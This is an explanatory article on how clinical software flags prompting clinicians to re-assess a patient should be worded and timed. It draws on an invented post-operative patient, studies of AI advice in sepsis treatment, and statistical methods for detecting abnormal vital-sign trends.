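# AI flags that prompt clinicians to re-assess a patient: what to flag and when to show it

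## What a re-assessment flag is and why its timing matters

A re-assessment flag is a message from clinical software that points to something about a patient and prompts a clinician to look at the case again. Usually it points to a measurement, a trend or an item of history that differs from what one would expect for this patient or for similar patients. It need not name a disease or propose a treatment. The designer of such a flag has to decide how the software computes it, how to word it, how many flags a ward's staff can tolerate, and when the clinician should see it. The timing can change how the flag affects the clinician's thinking.

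### One patient, three moments

Mrs Hall, an invented patient, is 68 and on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. Between 8 am and 6 am the next day, nurses take her pulse six times and get 66, 72, 78, 85, 92 and 98 beats a minute.

Her hospital, like most in the UK, uses NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which turns routine vital signs into points. On the Royal College of Physicians' chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), a pulse of 51 to 90 scores 0, 91 to 110 scores 1, 111 to 130 scores 2, and 131 or more scores 3. Mrs Hall's breathing, oxygen level, blood pressure, temperature and alertness have barely changed and score 0, so her total at six in the morning is 1. The college's companion chart, *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), classes a total of 0 to 4 as low risk and sets 5 as the key threshold for an urgent response. The nurses have followed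 the rules. A total of 1 requires new readings at least every four to six hours, so the next set may not come until noon.

Yet her heart is beating nearly 50% faster than it was a day earlier. Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues (2025), in *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2*, note that the score gives a snapshot, leaves out trends and relies on one "normal" range, though normal differs from person to person. A pulse of 98 means little in someone whose pulse is usually 90. Anyone who reads the six numbers in order will see the rise, but several people recorded them, each looking at one acceptable reading.

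Her pulse could be climbing for several reasons. According to the Royal College of Physicians' full report on NEWS2 (2017), a fast pulse can indicate sepsis, loss of fluid, heart failure, fever, pain or distress, a disturbed heart rhythm, an overactive thyroid or the effects of certain drugs. Pain is to be expected two days after surgery, but the cause could also be a leak from the bowel with infection spreading from it, which could kill her.

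Suppose software on the ward computes the trend and produces a flag: "Heart rate up from 66 to 98 over 22 hours." The ward doctor, Dr Reyes, reaches the bed at half past eight.

If the flag is on her patient list at eight, she reaches Mrs Hall already thinking about the pulse. This may help, if it leads her to examine the abdomen more carefully, find it tender and order a scan. But she may instead spend her ten minutes on the heart, order an ECG, and never ask why Mrs Hall has stopped eating.

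The flag could instead appear during the review, when Dr Reyes has read the notes and is talking to the patient. By then she suspects that this is pain but has not committed herself, so she can still easily change her mind. However, the flag would interrupt the conversation and add to what she already has to keep in mind.

The flag might instead appear as she saves her finished note, which reads "Sore, slept badly. More pain relief, home tomorrow". It then conflicts with a plan she has already made. She may go back to the patient, or she may decide that pain explains the fast pulse, and she may be right. If the flag comes at eleven, the nurses have already given the drug, someone has booked the transport home, and undoing the plan takes phone calls.

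### Four kinds of output

The software could have put something quite different in front of Dr Reyes.

| Output | What she might read | What it leaves to her |
|---|---|---|
| Flag of an unusual feature | Heart rate up from 66 to 98 over 22 hours | Whether it matters, what explains it, what to do |
| Risk score | 12% chance of transfer to intensive care within a day | What lies behind the risk, what to do |
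| Suggested diagnosis | Possible leak from the bowel | Whether she agrees, what to do |
| Recommended treatment | Give 500 mL of intravenous fluid | Whether to follow it |

Only the flag leaves the interpretation entirely to the clinician. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) distinguishes conventional instruments from current AI systems. Instruments such as laboratory analysers and monitors supply data for the clinician to interpret, while current AI systems supply interpretations, which enter the clinician's deliberation directly. A flag that points out an unusual feature is closer to instrument data than to an interpretation.

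A flag isn't neutral, though, because somebody decided that the software should track pulse and not appetite, and whatever appears on the screen draws attention away from whatever doesn't. The wording can also add an interpretation, as in "Heart rate rising, consider sepsis," which looks like a flag but suggests a diagnosis.

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that a screen of AI output should be treated as a collection of separate cues, each of which can influence the user's thinking in its own way. Researchers have mostly treated AI advice as a recommendation that the user accepts or rejects. The cues built for intensive-care physicians in this study included recommended plans, risk scores and unusual features. An unusual feature gives the physician something to explain rather than something to agree or disagree with. The physicians still wanted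 to look at the patient before seeing unusual features, even though these contain no opinion.

### How clinicians reason

Dr Reyes arrived at "pain" through recognition rather than by working through a list. Experienced clinicians mostly start this way. A few details match a pattern they have met before, and a likely explanation comes to mind almost at once. Psychologists call these stored patterns illness scripts. Sánchez describes them as linking what predisposes a person to a disease, how the disease works in the body and how it presents.

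The clinician then tests a small number of hypotheses by looking for information that would confirm one or rule it out. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* describes the usual division of work, in which fast, largely unconscious thinking generates the hypotheses and slow, deliberate thinking checks them. The number is small because working memory holds about four items, by the figure Sánchez cites. Vigilance also drops with tiredness, interruption and a heavy caseload.

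The clinician then revises the diagnosis based on how the patient responds to treatment. One intensive-care clinician told Sivaraman and colleagues that "response to treatment is diagnostic information." Physicians in intensive care often give a small amount of a treatment partly to see what happens. If Mrs Hall's pulse settles an hour after the painkiller, pain looks like a good explanation, but if it reaches 110, Dr Reyes needs another.

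So the same sentence about a heart rate is useful in different ways at different points. Before the clinician has recognised a pattern, it is one of the handful of details that bring the pattern to mind. While she is testing a diagnosis, it is evidence for or against it. After treatment has begun, it can be the first sign that the patient is not responding as the diagnosis predicts. Sivaraman and colleagues also cite a model of expert decision-making in which people under time pressure weigh possible plans one at a time instead of comparing several. They suggest that this may be part of why a second opinion so often fails to change the mind of an expert who has already formed a judgement. An expert considering only one plan has no alternative for the new information to support.

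Sánchez concludes from the literature that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as biased thinking does, and that training aimed only at removing bias has given inconsistent results. Slowing clinicians down therefore addresses only part of the problem. A flag can also supply a fact that the clinician overlooked, but if she doesn't know what the fact implies, just prompting her to think again won't help her much.

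### Anchoring, automation bias and alert fatigue

Three kinds of error come up whenever people argue about when to show a flag.

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first judgement or information one meets. AHRQ PSNet's *Evidence for anchoring bias during physician decision-making* (2023), a summary on the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes doctors sticking to an initial diagnosis although later evidence points elsewhere. Dr Reyes may be doing this when she explains the pulse away as pain. Software can also supply the anchor, as it would if the eight o'clock flag fixed her attention on the heart and she neglected the abdomen. Anchoring worsens a related error, premature closure, which is the failure to consider alternatives once a first impression has formed. AHRQ PSNet suggests that clinicians ask themselves what else it could be.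 A flag after the first assessment prompts that question and adds a piece of evidence.

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's output. It can lead a clinician to follow incorrect advice or to miss a problem that the machine did not flag. *Deciding with the machine*, a commentary on nursing, gives the example of a novice who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system has flagged nothing. *MDEF-AI*, a proposal for evaluating clinical AI, adds that the more clinicians trust a system, the more they will take the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe. A ward that gets used to good trend flags may start to treat every unflagged patient as stable.

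Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians receive so many alerts that they become desensitised to them. AHRQ PSNet's primer on alert fatigue explains that this happens because most alerts have no clinical consequence and ignoring them is usually correct. Clinicians then ignore the few that matter as well, out of habit.

### What it means for a flag to be right

Three numbers describe how accurately software flags patients. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the problem whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the problem whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct. Clinicians notice this last number most directly because they see flags one at a time.

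The three measures can look very different for the same software. In a hospital with 1,000 inpatients, 20 of whom will become critically ill within a day, software with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would flag 16 of the 20. It would also flag 10% of the other 980, which is 98 people, so 16 of its 114 flags would be correct, a positive predictive value of 14%. In a unit where 200 of every 1,000 patients will become critically ill, the same software would flag 160 of them and 80 of the other 800. Its positive predictive value would be 67%, because critical illness is more common there.

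Even the count of 16 correct flags overstates how useful the software is. If the nurses were already worried about ten of those patients, only six of the 114 flags, about 5%, were both correct and new to anyone. That share is the new-information yield. It matters because, according to Sivaraman and colleagues, clinicians frequently complain that systems that mark patients as high-risk highlight cases that are irrelevant or already known to them.

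It is also unclear what "correct" should mean for a flag of an unusual feature. Mrs Hall's pulse did rise, so her flag is correct in the narrowest sense. To calculate a positive predictive value, the designer has to choose an event that would make the flag worth having, such as a later transfer to intensive care or a clinician's judgement on re-assessment that the finding needed action.

Catching a few more patients can add a lot of work for staff. When the Royal College of Physicians revised its score, it had to decide how staff should respond when a patient had one very abnormal vital sign but a low total. An analysis of a large set of patient records had found that escalating care for any single sign scoring 3, instead of waiting for a total of 5, would increase the workload by 40% and detect only 3% more of the bad outcomes. The college stopped treating the two triggers as equivalent.

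### Sepsis and intensive care in brief

Mrs Hall's pulse may be an early sign of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection injures its own organs. Much of the work on AI support for treatment decisions concerns septic patients in intensive care, where staff monitor patients closely and support failing organs with machines and drugs.

The main concern here is low blood pressure, which starves the organs of blood. Doctors raise it mainly with intravenous fluids, which fill the circulation, and drugs called vasopressors. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which publishes the international guidelines, suggests fluids first and vasopressors if the pressure remains low. For patients whose organs are getting too little blood, it suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight within three hours, or about two litres for someone weighing 70 kg. The first-choice vasopressor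 is norepinephrine. The usual target is a mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) of 65 mm Hg, or 60 to 65 in patients aged 65 and over. The campaign suggests removing fluid after the acute phase, starting with diuretics, which make the kidneys excrete more water.

Excess fluid collects in the lungs, and vasopressors can contribute to irregular heart rhythms. Patients with heart failure or kidney disease are less able to tolerate too much or too little treatment. After the first fluids, the guidelines allow physicians to give more either generously or sparingly, depending on the patient, and the campaign rates the evidence on that choice as low certainty. Physicians therefore watch the patient and reconsider treatment, so a prompt to re-assess might be useful.

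### The design problem

A re-assessment flag shown early may influence the clinician before she has formed her own view. Waiting lets her judge the patient independently, but it also gives her time to become attached to her first impression. She may discount a late flag, or it may arrive after she has made the decision. The designer therefore has to choose between the risk of anchoring her to the flag and the risk of anchoring her to her own first impression.

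Every flag also takes clinicians' time, whenever it appears. The intensive-care teams that Sivaraman and colleagues followed on morning rounds typically reviewed five to ten patients in two hours, or 12 to 24 minutes each. If each of the 114 daily flags in the imaginary hospital above took five minutes, clinicians would spend nine and a half hours a day on them, including more than eight hours on patients who were not about to become critically ill.

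Timing a flag is also difficult in practice because software cannot directly detect when a doctor has made up her mind. It can record that she opened the chart, signed an order or saved a note, so a rule such as "after the first assessment" has to rely on one of those events. Dr Reyes may have settled on pain while walking across the ward, which none of them would capture.

A patient can also get worse before the doctor assesses her. Mrs Hall's reading of 92 came at one in the morning, when her pulse was already 26 beats per minute above its starting rate. If the flag is held back until Dr Reyes has formed her own impression, it will appear seven and a half hours after that reading.

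## What clinicians do with flags of unusual features

Dr Reyes is invented, but researchers have watched real physicians react to a similar flag. Before Sivaraman and colleagues introduced any software, two of them joined six intensive-care teams on morning rounds, in four hospitals of one large academic system, and noted how the teams reasoned about septic patients. Afterwards they interviewed some of the clinicians about the day's hardest cases and how AI might help. The clinicians mostly wanted help with complicated patients, such as those who also had heart failure or liver disease. Their practice also varied widely, even within one hospital system.

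The researchers then built software and tried it with 25 clinical fellows, doctors who have finished their residency and are starting to make treatment decisions on their own. Each fellow spent 30 to 45 minutes on a video call reviewing the cases of four real septic patients under false names. The screen showed a written summary and 56 measurements and other indicators with their recent history. The fellows were asked to imagine they were preparing for morning rounds, think aloud, and settle on a plan for the next four hours that could include fluids, vasopressors, diuretics or a combination. For three of the four patients, a box beside the chart showed AI output, which the fellows could consult at any time and use as they wished.

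The researchers prepared eight kinds of information for the box and combined them into seven screens. Each fellow saw three of the screens.

| Information | What the fellow saw | What it did in the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical features | Up to three findings the patient shared with similar patients | Nothing the researchers could observe |
| Unusual features | The findings that differed most from those of similar patients | Sent fellows to sort out contradictory signs |
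| Risk score | The chance of death, or of needing vasopressors | Raised confidence in a plan; a middling score favoured a small trial treatment |
| Difference in risk between plans | Whether similar patients fared better on one plan | Tipped the choice between two plausible plans, or raised doubts about one |
| How common a plan was | How often clinicians chose it for similar patients | Reassured fellows, or unsettled them if the plan was rare |
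| Consensus | Whether clinicians chose one plan in over 60% of similar cases | Drew fellows towards the usual plan |
| Mention of a plan | A treatment named on the screen | Brought that treatment to mind |
| Recommended plan | One plan presented as the best | Fellows accepted it, rejected it or adapted it |

The unusual features appeared on only one screen, alongside the typical ones. The software identified them by comparing the patient with the 100 most similar past cases. That screen showed no risk score or treatment, so it comes close to a flag that only prompts re-assessment.

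The list of typical features did not visibly influence any clinician's reasoning, which Sivaraman and colleagues take as a sign that clinicians were looking mainly for anomalies. The list might also reassure a physician who doesn't mention it, and a think-aloud session would miss that. But this study gives a designer who is short of screen space no reason to keep the list.

### Deborah Walker's heart valve

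The clearest example of the flag at work is a patient the researchers called Deborah Walker. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that reused her case and includes the vignette. She is 64, has sepsis from pneumonia, and is on a ventilator and already receiving norepinephrine. Over four hours her mean arterial pressure has dropped from 63 to 57, well below the usual target of 65.

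She may need more fluid, but her lungs crackle and her chest X-ray is cloudy on both sides, which could be from the pneumonia or from fluid already in her lungs. If her heart is weak, more fluid will make her breathing worse. A recent echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) showed normal pumping and no significant valve disease.

The software flagged Deborah's history of valve disease, which on its own is a reason to limit fluid. Five fellows saw this flag, and four of them spent extra time checking other signs of how well her heart was working. They decided that the old valve problem had resolved and that she could take more fluid. One described getting "less of a sense of heart failure." None of the six fellows who had no AI output for Deborah gave more than a litre, and fellows who saw the other screens were often cautious too.

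So the flag pushed the decision in the opposite direction from the one it seemed to suggest. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "resolving contradictions" and suggest that the flag enabled a bolder decision by focusing the fellows' attention on a particular issue. It probably turned a vague worry into a question they could answer from the chart. A physician who is vaguely uneasy about the heart of a patient with crackling lungs can hedge by giving a small amount of fluid, but one who reads "valve disease" and then finds a clean scan has a reason to stop worrying.

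If Deborah's chart had contained no recent scan, the same flag would probably have made the fellows more cautious. Whether it made them more or less cautious depended on what else they could find. A flag of an unusual feature gives clinicians no recommendation to follow, so it should be judged by whether they looked at something they would otherwise have skipped, and whether their decision was better for it.

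The think-aloud study did not score decisions, so it does not show whether the extra fluid was good for Deborah. For the later experiment, five senior intensive-care physicians rated every treatment option for her and five other patients. Deborah's case was one of the three they had to discuss most before they could agree.

### When physicians wanted the flag

One of the fellows who wanted to see the unusual features second (P23) said, "I still want to look through first myself."

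Another fellow, P3, explained what this would mean for Heather Thompson, a woman with cirrhosis and sepsis whose heart rate the software had flagged. In the published vignette it is 56, which is slow for someone with sepsis and low blood pressure, since the heart usually speeds up to compensate. P3 would begin by treating her like a patient with a normal heart rate, and would "as a second pass, think a little bit harder about her heart rate" only if that went badly. P3 did not dispute the flag, but it came too early to be useful, because the standard treatment would itself show whether the slow heart rate mattered.

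Fellows were particularly interested in the flag when a new trend appeared in the data or the patient failed to improve. The intensive-care teams had described the same situations. One physician, C6, said that if a patient is still on vasopressors after several days, the team may have missed a source of infection, or something other than sepsis may be keeping the blood pressure low. C6 wanted a tool that would interrupt habitual thinking with the prompt "Hey, take a step back and pause." The interview took place before the researchers had built any flags, so C6 was not reacting to a working tool.

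Physicians' openness to AI also depended on the kind of decision. When clinicians first suspect sepsis, guidelines and hospital policy largely determine what they do, and they start antibiotics and fluids with little hesitation. One said that a delay probably does far more harm than overtreating at the start. Physicians didn't expect AI to change their minds at this stage and wanted it, if anything, to confirm that they were following the guideline. They were more open to help with decisions that protocols leave to judgement, where one physician in a specialised unit said there was no evidence to guide them. These included how much fluid to give after the first litres and which support to withdraw first as a patient recovers.

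These preferences can conflict. Mrs Hall's rising pulse is a new trend, which is a reason to show the flag at once, but Dr Reyes has not yet seen her, which is a reason to wait. Nobody asked the fellows which preference should take priority.

Leaving physicians to say when they need help also risks missing those who wrongly think a case is straightforward. They have little interest in a prompt to reconsider, though they need it most. Sivaraman and colleagues chose all four patients for their complexity, yet many fellows found some of the cases straightforward. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, first showing physicians what other clinicians did for similar patients and then using unusual features to help them update their assessment. Seeing what other clinicians did led several fellows to doubt their initial plan.

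Clinicians who form their own view first may still not weigh the software's output carefully. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex cases with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. One physician talked through a complete antibiotic plan, asked the model only about the dose of one drug, and stopped reading when the dose appeared. The physician dismissed the rest of the answer, which included reasoning and alternative treatments. Clinicians skimmed the model's output like this in 70% of the encounters.

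Five of the 12 worked under a different arrangement. For one of the cases, they had to write a note to an imaginary specialist, summarising the patient and asking a specific question, before they could use the model. These clinicians checked whether the answer had identified the patient's main problem, and they criticised the order of its steps. The comparison is small, and the researchers also presented the model as a specialist, so the effect of the note can't be separated from the effect of that framing. But putting the case and the uncertainty into words may be what helps, and a physician who has only settled on a plan may use the software to confirm it. A flag shown after the first assessment could reach a physician in either state.

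### How strong the evidence is

Fellows said they wanted to see the flag second, and some acted on that preference. One had formed a hypothesis about a patient and two possible plans before showing any sign of having looked at the AI box. But the box was visible throughout each case, and Sivaraman and colleagues did not assign some fellows to see it early and others late, or compare the decisions of those who looked early with those of fellows who looked late. People can be wrong about which kind of help improves their work, so only an experiment that varies when clinicians see the flag can show whether seeing it second improves their decisions.

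The study's evidence on how flags of unusual features influence decisions comes from only ten or eleven decisions. The researchers showed each screen for two of the four patients, in this case Deborah and Heather, and observed five or six decisions for each combination of patient and screen. The contrast over Deborah's fluids compares five fellows with six. Physicians differ a great deal in how freely they give fluid, as the researchers had seen on the wards, so two or three generous prescribers in the same group could have produced much of that contrast. It is harder to attribute to chance that four out of five fellows checked the heart straight after a flag about the heart.

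All the participants in the sessions were fellows. The researchers chose them partly because they expected fellows to be less certain about complex cases and so to benefit more from support. A physician with twenty years in intensive care may already have checked the heart, or may ignore the flag.

Each case also ended once the fellow had named a plan, so nobody gave Deborah the fluid and saw how her blood pressure responded. The fellows said they would want the flag when a patient wasn't responding to treatment, but the study didn't include that situation.

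### A larger experiment with imperfect advice

In October 2026 Sivaraman and colleagues reported a follow-up that dealt with some of these weaknesses. This time they measured the quality of decisions, and they recruited 228 critical-care physicians, over 90% of whom had at least five years' experience in intensive care. However, the software gave advice about treatments and did not flag unusual features, and the experiment did not vary when the advice appeared.

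The advice came from the same model as before. The researchers had already compared its recommendations with what clinicians did for 6,928 past patients, and estimated that the model's choices would have led to better outcomes overall. That estimated advantage disappeared for patients who had abnormal results in many organ systems or whose plausible treatments differed widely, the cases where physicians most wanted help.

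Each physician chose treatment for four to six complex patients, including Deborah and Heather, from 14 to 16 options per patient. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Every physician also handled one patient without advice. The five senior physicians had scored all the options beforehand without seeing the AI's output, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest score for that patient.

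| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

In the main analysis, physicians who saw one recommended treatment had about twice the odds of making an optimal choice as those who saw options to avoid. This was the only statistically significant difference between groups, so none of the three kinds of advice differed significantly from no advice. The recommended treatment came closest, but if it had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cut-off.

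These results depend somewhat on the method of analysis. The researchers had planned to compare the experts' seven-point scores, but switched to the share of optimal choices because it was easier to interpret. On the original analysis, showing the recommended treatment was still better than showing the options to avoid, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). A supplementary analysis, which also accepted treatments that were good enough and adjusted for the quality of the advice, did find that showing the recommended treatment was significantly better than leaving decisions unaided. A single recommendation may plausibly help, but the experiment does not establish that it does.

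More surprisingly, physicians who saw the recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, while always following it would have led them to the best treatment only 31.8% of the time.

### How physicians adapted weak advice

Sivaraman and colleagues laid out the treatments on a grid, with fluid choices along one side and vasopressor choices along the other. They then counted how often physicians chose exactly the plan the software recommended and how often they chose one that was a step away on either fluids or vasopressors, but not both.

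Physicians who saw the software's recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians who didn't see it. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones, so physicians were not simply filtering out bad advice. When the recommendation was poor, they chose a plan next to it 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% without advice, although that increase was not statistically significant by itself. When the recommendation was good, they chose a plan next to it 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% without advice. Under poor advice, a plan next to the recommendation was far more likely to be optimal than one further away. Physicians often accepted the software's fluid plan but changed the vasopressors.

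The researchers think physicians did this because advice they disagreed with made them reconsider the patient. If so, even a mediocre recommendation could work as a re-assessment flag. But the evidence for this is thin. Of the 158 physicians who left written comments at the end of the study, seven said the advice had made them think harder about the case or re-evaluate it. Five of those seven had seen the single recommendation. One explained that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient" because it felt like having someone watch and judge the decision, which has little to do with what the advice said.

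After each case, the researchers also asked how the AI had influenced the physician's thinking. Physicians who saw the single recommendation were more likely to report that it had given them an initial plan or made them second-guess their own. They also reported re-assessing the patient somewhat more often, but that difference between the three kinds of advice was not significant. Doubting a plan doesn't always lead to re-examining the patient, since a physician can change a dose without looking at the chart again.

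A simpler explanation, in which no physician re-assesses the patient, would produce much the same pattern. Suppose that every recommendation, good or poor, pulls physicians a little way towards it. When the advice is good, many physicians are already one step away, so the pull moves them onto the recommended treatment and fewer choose an adjacent one. When the advice is poor, most start further away, and the same pull leaves them one step short of it. The researchers added the analysis of adjacent choices after collecting the data, and it can't distinguish a physician who re-assessed the patient from one who compromised between their own choice and the recommendation.

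### Describing or recommending

In the follow-up, the most direct advice had the best results, and 23 physicians in the group that saw options to avoid wrote that they would rather know what to do than what not to do. These results don't show whether recommending a treatment works better than only describing the patient, because all three screens named treatments and none described the patient.

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*. They gave 35 emergency, surgical and critical-care clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured patients, based on real cases from a children's hospital, with a clock counting down. The clinicians had to decide, among other things, whether each patient needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed brain surgery. In some cases, a display collected the findings as they came in, marked the abnormal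 ones and showed which vital signs were changing. In others, the display also recommended for or against each of the two treatments once all the findings were in. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

Clinicians' odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the recommendations as with no AI. With the description alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high, which was not significantly different from no AI. The two displays also did not differ significantly from each other, so the description may have had a smaller benefit that a study of this size could not detect.

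Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that the description did not challenge clinicians, who often decided early and could read a list of abnormal findings as support for what they already thought. A recommendation that contradicted them was harder to fit with that view. One emergency physician valued such a recommendation even when it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think." However, clinicians corrected only 15 of the 66 decisions in which they had already chosen the wrong answer when a correct recommendation appeared.

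The display also differed somewhat from a flag of an unusual feature, because it showed all the relevant findings and marked every abnormal one, and most badly injured patients have several. Deborah's flag picked out one fact that did not fit the rest of her chart, which gave the fellows a contradiction to resolve. A general list of abnormal values may not do that. Mastrianni and colleagues note that other ways of presenting information might prompt more reflection.

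Recommendations can do harm when the software is wrong. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, participants decided whether to call the police to an emergency, with help from a model that the researchers had in some cases made biased. When the biased model recommended calling the police, participants tended to do so, and their decisions became biased too. When it only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased. Flags from an unbiased model still influenced the clinicians among them, whose odds of calling the police were about 1.6 times as high after a flag. Descriptions seem to influence people less than recommendations do, which limits both the harm from a bad model and the benefit from a good one. A "risk of violence" is already a judgement, so a plain fact such as a rising pulse might influence people even less.

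The two kinds of output also affect different parts of a physician's reasoning. Another of the four patients in the think-aloud study, Richard Sullivan, was in his seventies, and his worsening breathing may have come from too much fluid. Every AI screen that fellows saw for him mentioned diuretics, though not always as a recommendation. Of the 19 fellows who saw one, 12 considered giving diuretics and nine of those gave them. Of the six who had no AI, one considered it. One fellow who gave diuretics admitted that the idea might not otherwise have come up. Naming a treatment gives a physician with only one plan in mind a second one to consider, while a flag of an unusual feature can change how she sees the patient but doesn't suggest another plan.

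Both studies used Deborah's case with the same underlying model, which allows a rough comparison. Fellows who saw the flag about her heart valve checked her heart and leaned towards more fluid. In the follow-up, physicians who saw a recommended treatment were 18 percentage points more likely than unaided physicians to give no fluid and add a vasopressor. This is only suggestive, because the participants differed in experience and the first group was tiny. But it fits the idea that physicians move towards a recommended treatment, whereas after a flag their choice can depend on what they find in the chart.

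Clinicians' stated preferences do not resolve the choice. In observations by Rahdari and colleagues, clinicians disliked ranked lists and percentages and wanted one clear answer. The written comments in the follow-up included 12 requests for more specific advice and eight for a descriptive summary of the patient.

Where the model's judgement is doubtful, it is safer for the software to report a relevant fact about the patient than to recommend a treatment, because the fact only has to be true and the clinician can check it. Recommending a treatment requires choosing well, and in the complex cases of the follow-up, the software's single recommendation would have been optimal less than a third of the time. However, reporting a fact may not change the mind of a clinician who already has an explanation for it.

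Dr Reyes, who has explained Mrs Hall's fast pulse as pain, is in that position. Adding "possible leak from the bowel" to the flag would give her an alternative, but could mislead her if it were wrong. Deborah's case suggests a middle option, which is to report a fact that conflicts with the clinician's own explanation. A flag reading "Heart rate still 98 an hour after pain relief" would name no disease or treatment, but would make it harder for Dr Reyes to attribute the fast pulse to pain. None of these studies tested a flag worded like that, and the software could not produce it until she had made her first assessment and the nurses had acted on it.

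## How software decides that a patient is unusual

A measurement is unusual only in comparison with something else. Software could compare a patient's pulse with those of other patients on the ward, with the same patient's pulse a day earlier, with the pulses of similar patients in the past, or with the pulse a doctor would expect given the patient's temperature and blood pressure. The same reading can be ordinary by one comparison and extreme by another, so the choice of comparison largely determines which patients the software flags.

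### The ward average and the patient's own baseline

The simplest method measures how far a reading lies from an average. The unit is the standard deviation (SD), which describes how widely readings usually spread around that average:

z = (reading − average) / SD

Suppose Mrs Hall's pulse at noon is 104. If pulses on the ward average 88 with an SD of 16, her z is (104 − 88) / 16 = 1.0. About one patient in six has a pulse at least that far above average, so this comparison gives no reason to flag her. But her first three readings were 66, 72 and 78, which average 72 with an SD of 6. Against that baseline her z is (104 − 72) / 6 = 5.3, which should almost never happen by chance.

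*Is It You or Your Environment?* (2026), a proposal for interpreting data from wearable sensors, gives the example of a resting heart rate of 48 beats per minute. This is healthy in an endurance runner, but in a sedentary 60-year-old it is a reason to look for a fault in the heart's natural pacemaker. Comparing the reading with a population average cannot distinguish these two cases, but comparing it with each person's earlier readings might.

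The 5.3 is shakier than it looks, though, because three readings give little idea of how much a person's pulse normally varies. Statisticians allow for this by widening the range in which they expect 95% of new readings to fall:

average ± t × SD × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of earlier readings, and t is a multiplier that grows as n shrinks. If Mrs Hall's average of 72 and SD of 6 came from 30 readings, t would be 2.05 and the range would be 60 to 84. With her three readings, t is 4.30 and the range is 42 to 102. Her reading of 104 is just outside that range, and her 98 at six in the morning was inside it. The three earlier readings were already rising, so her baseline may include the start of the illness.

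Shah, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers*, found the same problem in nearly two billion blood test results. They compared three kinds of normal range. The population range covers the middle 95% of results from apparently healthy people, and the personal range comes only from the patient's earlier results. For the combined range, a model predicts the patient's next result from their history, on the assumption that the result will be a healthy one by population standards. These are the results for intensive-care patients:

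| Range | Results marked abnormal | Share of "normal" results (by the population range) marked abnormal | Hospital deaths per 100 patients with such a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 50.2% | – | – |
| Personal | 68.1% | 37% | 10 |
| Combined | 55.8% | 9% | 13 |

The personal range flagged four times as many extra results as the combined range, and the patients with those results were somewhat less likely to die. Among outpatients, by far the largest group, a result outside the personal range was almost no help in predicting who would die. But in every group, patients whose results were further from their own average died more often. Distance from a patient's own average therefore does help predict death, but the personal ranges were too narrow.

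The combined range was no better than the population range at ranking patients by their risk of death overall. It is more useful for patients like Mrs Hall, whose results fall within the population range. In intensive care, a quarter of the results it marked went on to fall outside the population range, typically about 35 hours later.

A personal baseline helps more with some measurements than with others. The size of red blood cells varies much less within one person than between people, so a small change from a patient's usual size can stand out. Potassium and glucose can vary nearly as much within one person as across the population, so knowing a patient's usual level adds less.

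Many patients arrive without a baseline. In *Using Patient-Held Devices to Measure Variations in Resting Heart Rate*, den Duijn, Hajjaj and colleagues (2025) screened 1,137 people who came to 34 hospitals with an acute illness, and found usable heart rate data on the phones or watches of only 84. On average, these patients' resting heart rate had risen before the visit but stayed within the normal range for early warning scores. Those with larger rises were less likely to be admitted, so a larger rise did not necessarily mean a sicker patient.

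### The slope over time

Software can instead fit a straight line through the recent readings and use its slope:

slope = Σ(t − mean t)(x − mean x) / Σ(t − mean t)²

Here x is a reading and t is its time. Mrs Hall's six readings up to 6 a.m. spanned 22 hours, so they were 4.4 hours apart on average. If we treat them as evenly spaced, her pulse was rising by 6.5 beats per minute between readings, or about 1.5 an hour.

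A slope can reveal a change that comparing two readings would miss. If Mrs Hall's pulse normally fluctuates with an SD of 6, the difference between two readings varies by chance with an SD of about 8.5, so her last rise, from 92 to 98, is unremarkable. A slope through six readings varies by chance with an SD of only about 1.4, and her slope of 6.5 is more than four times that SD.

*The value of vital sign trends for detecting clinical deterioration* (Churpek, Adhikari and Edelson, 2016) found a similar difference in 269,999 hospital admissions. The study measured how well vital signs predicted death, cardiac arrest or transfer to intensive care by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who deteriorates than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding trends to current readings raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.78.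 Of the individual ways to measure a trend, the slope helped most, raising the AUC by 0.013 on average, while the change from the previous reading made predictions slightly worse.

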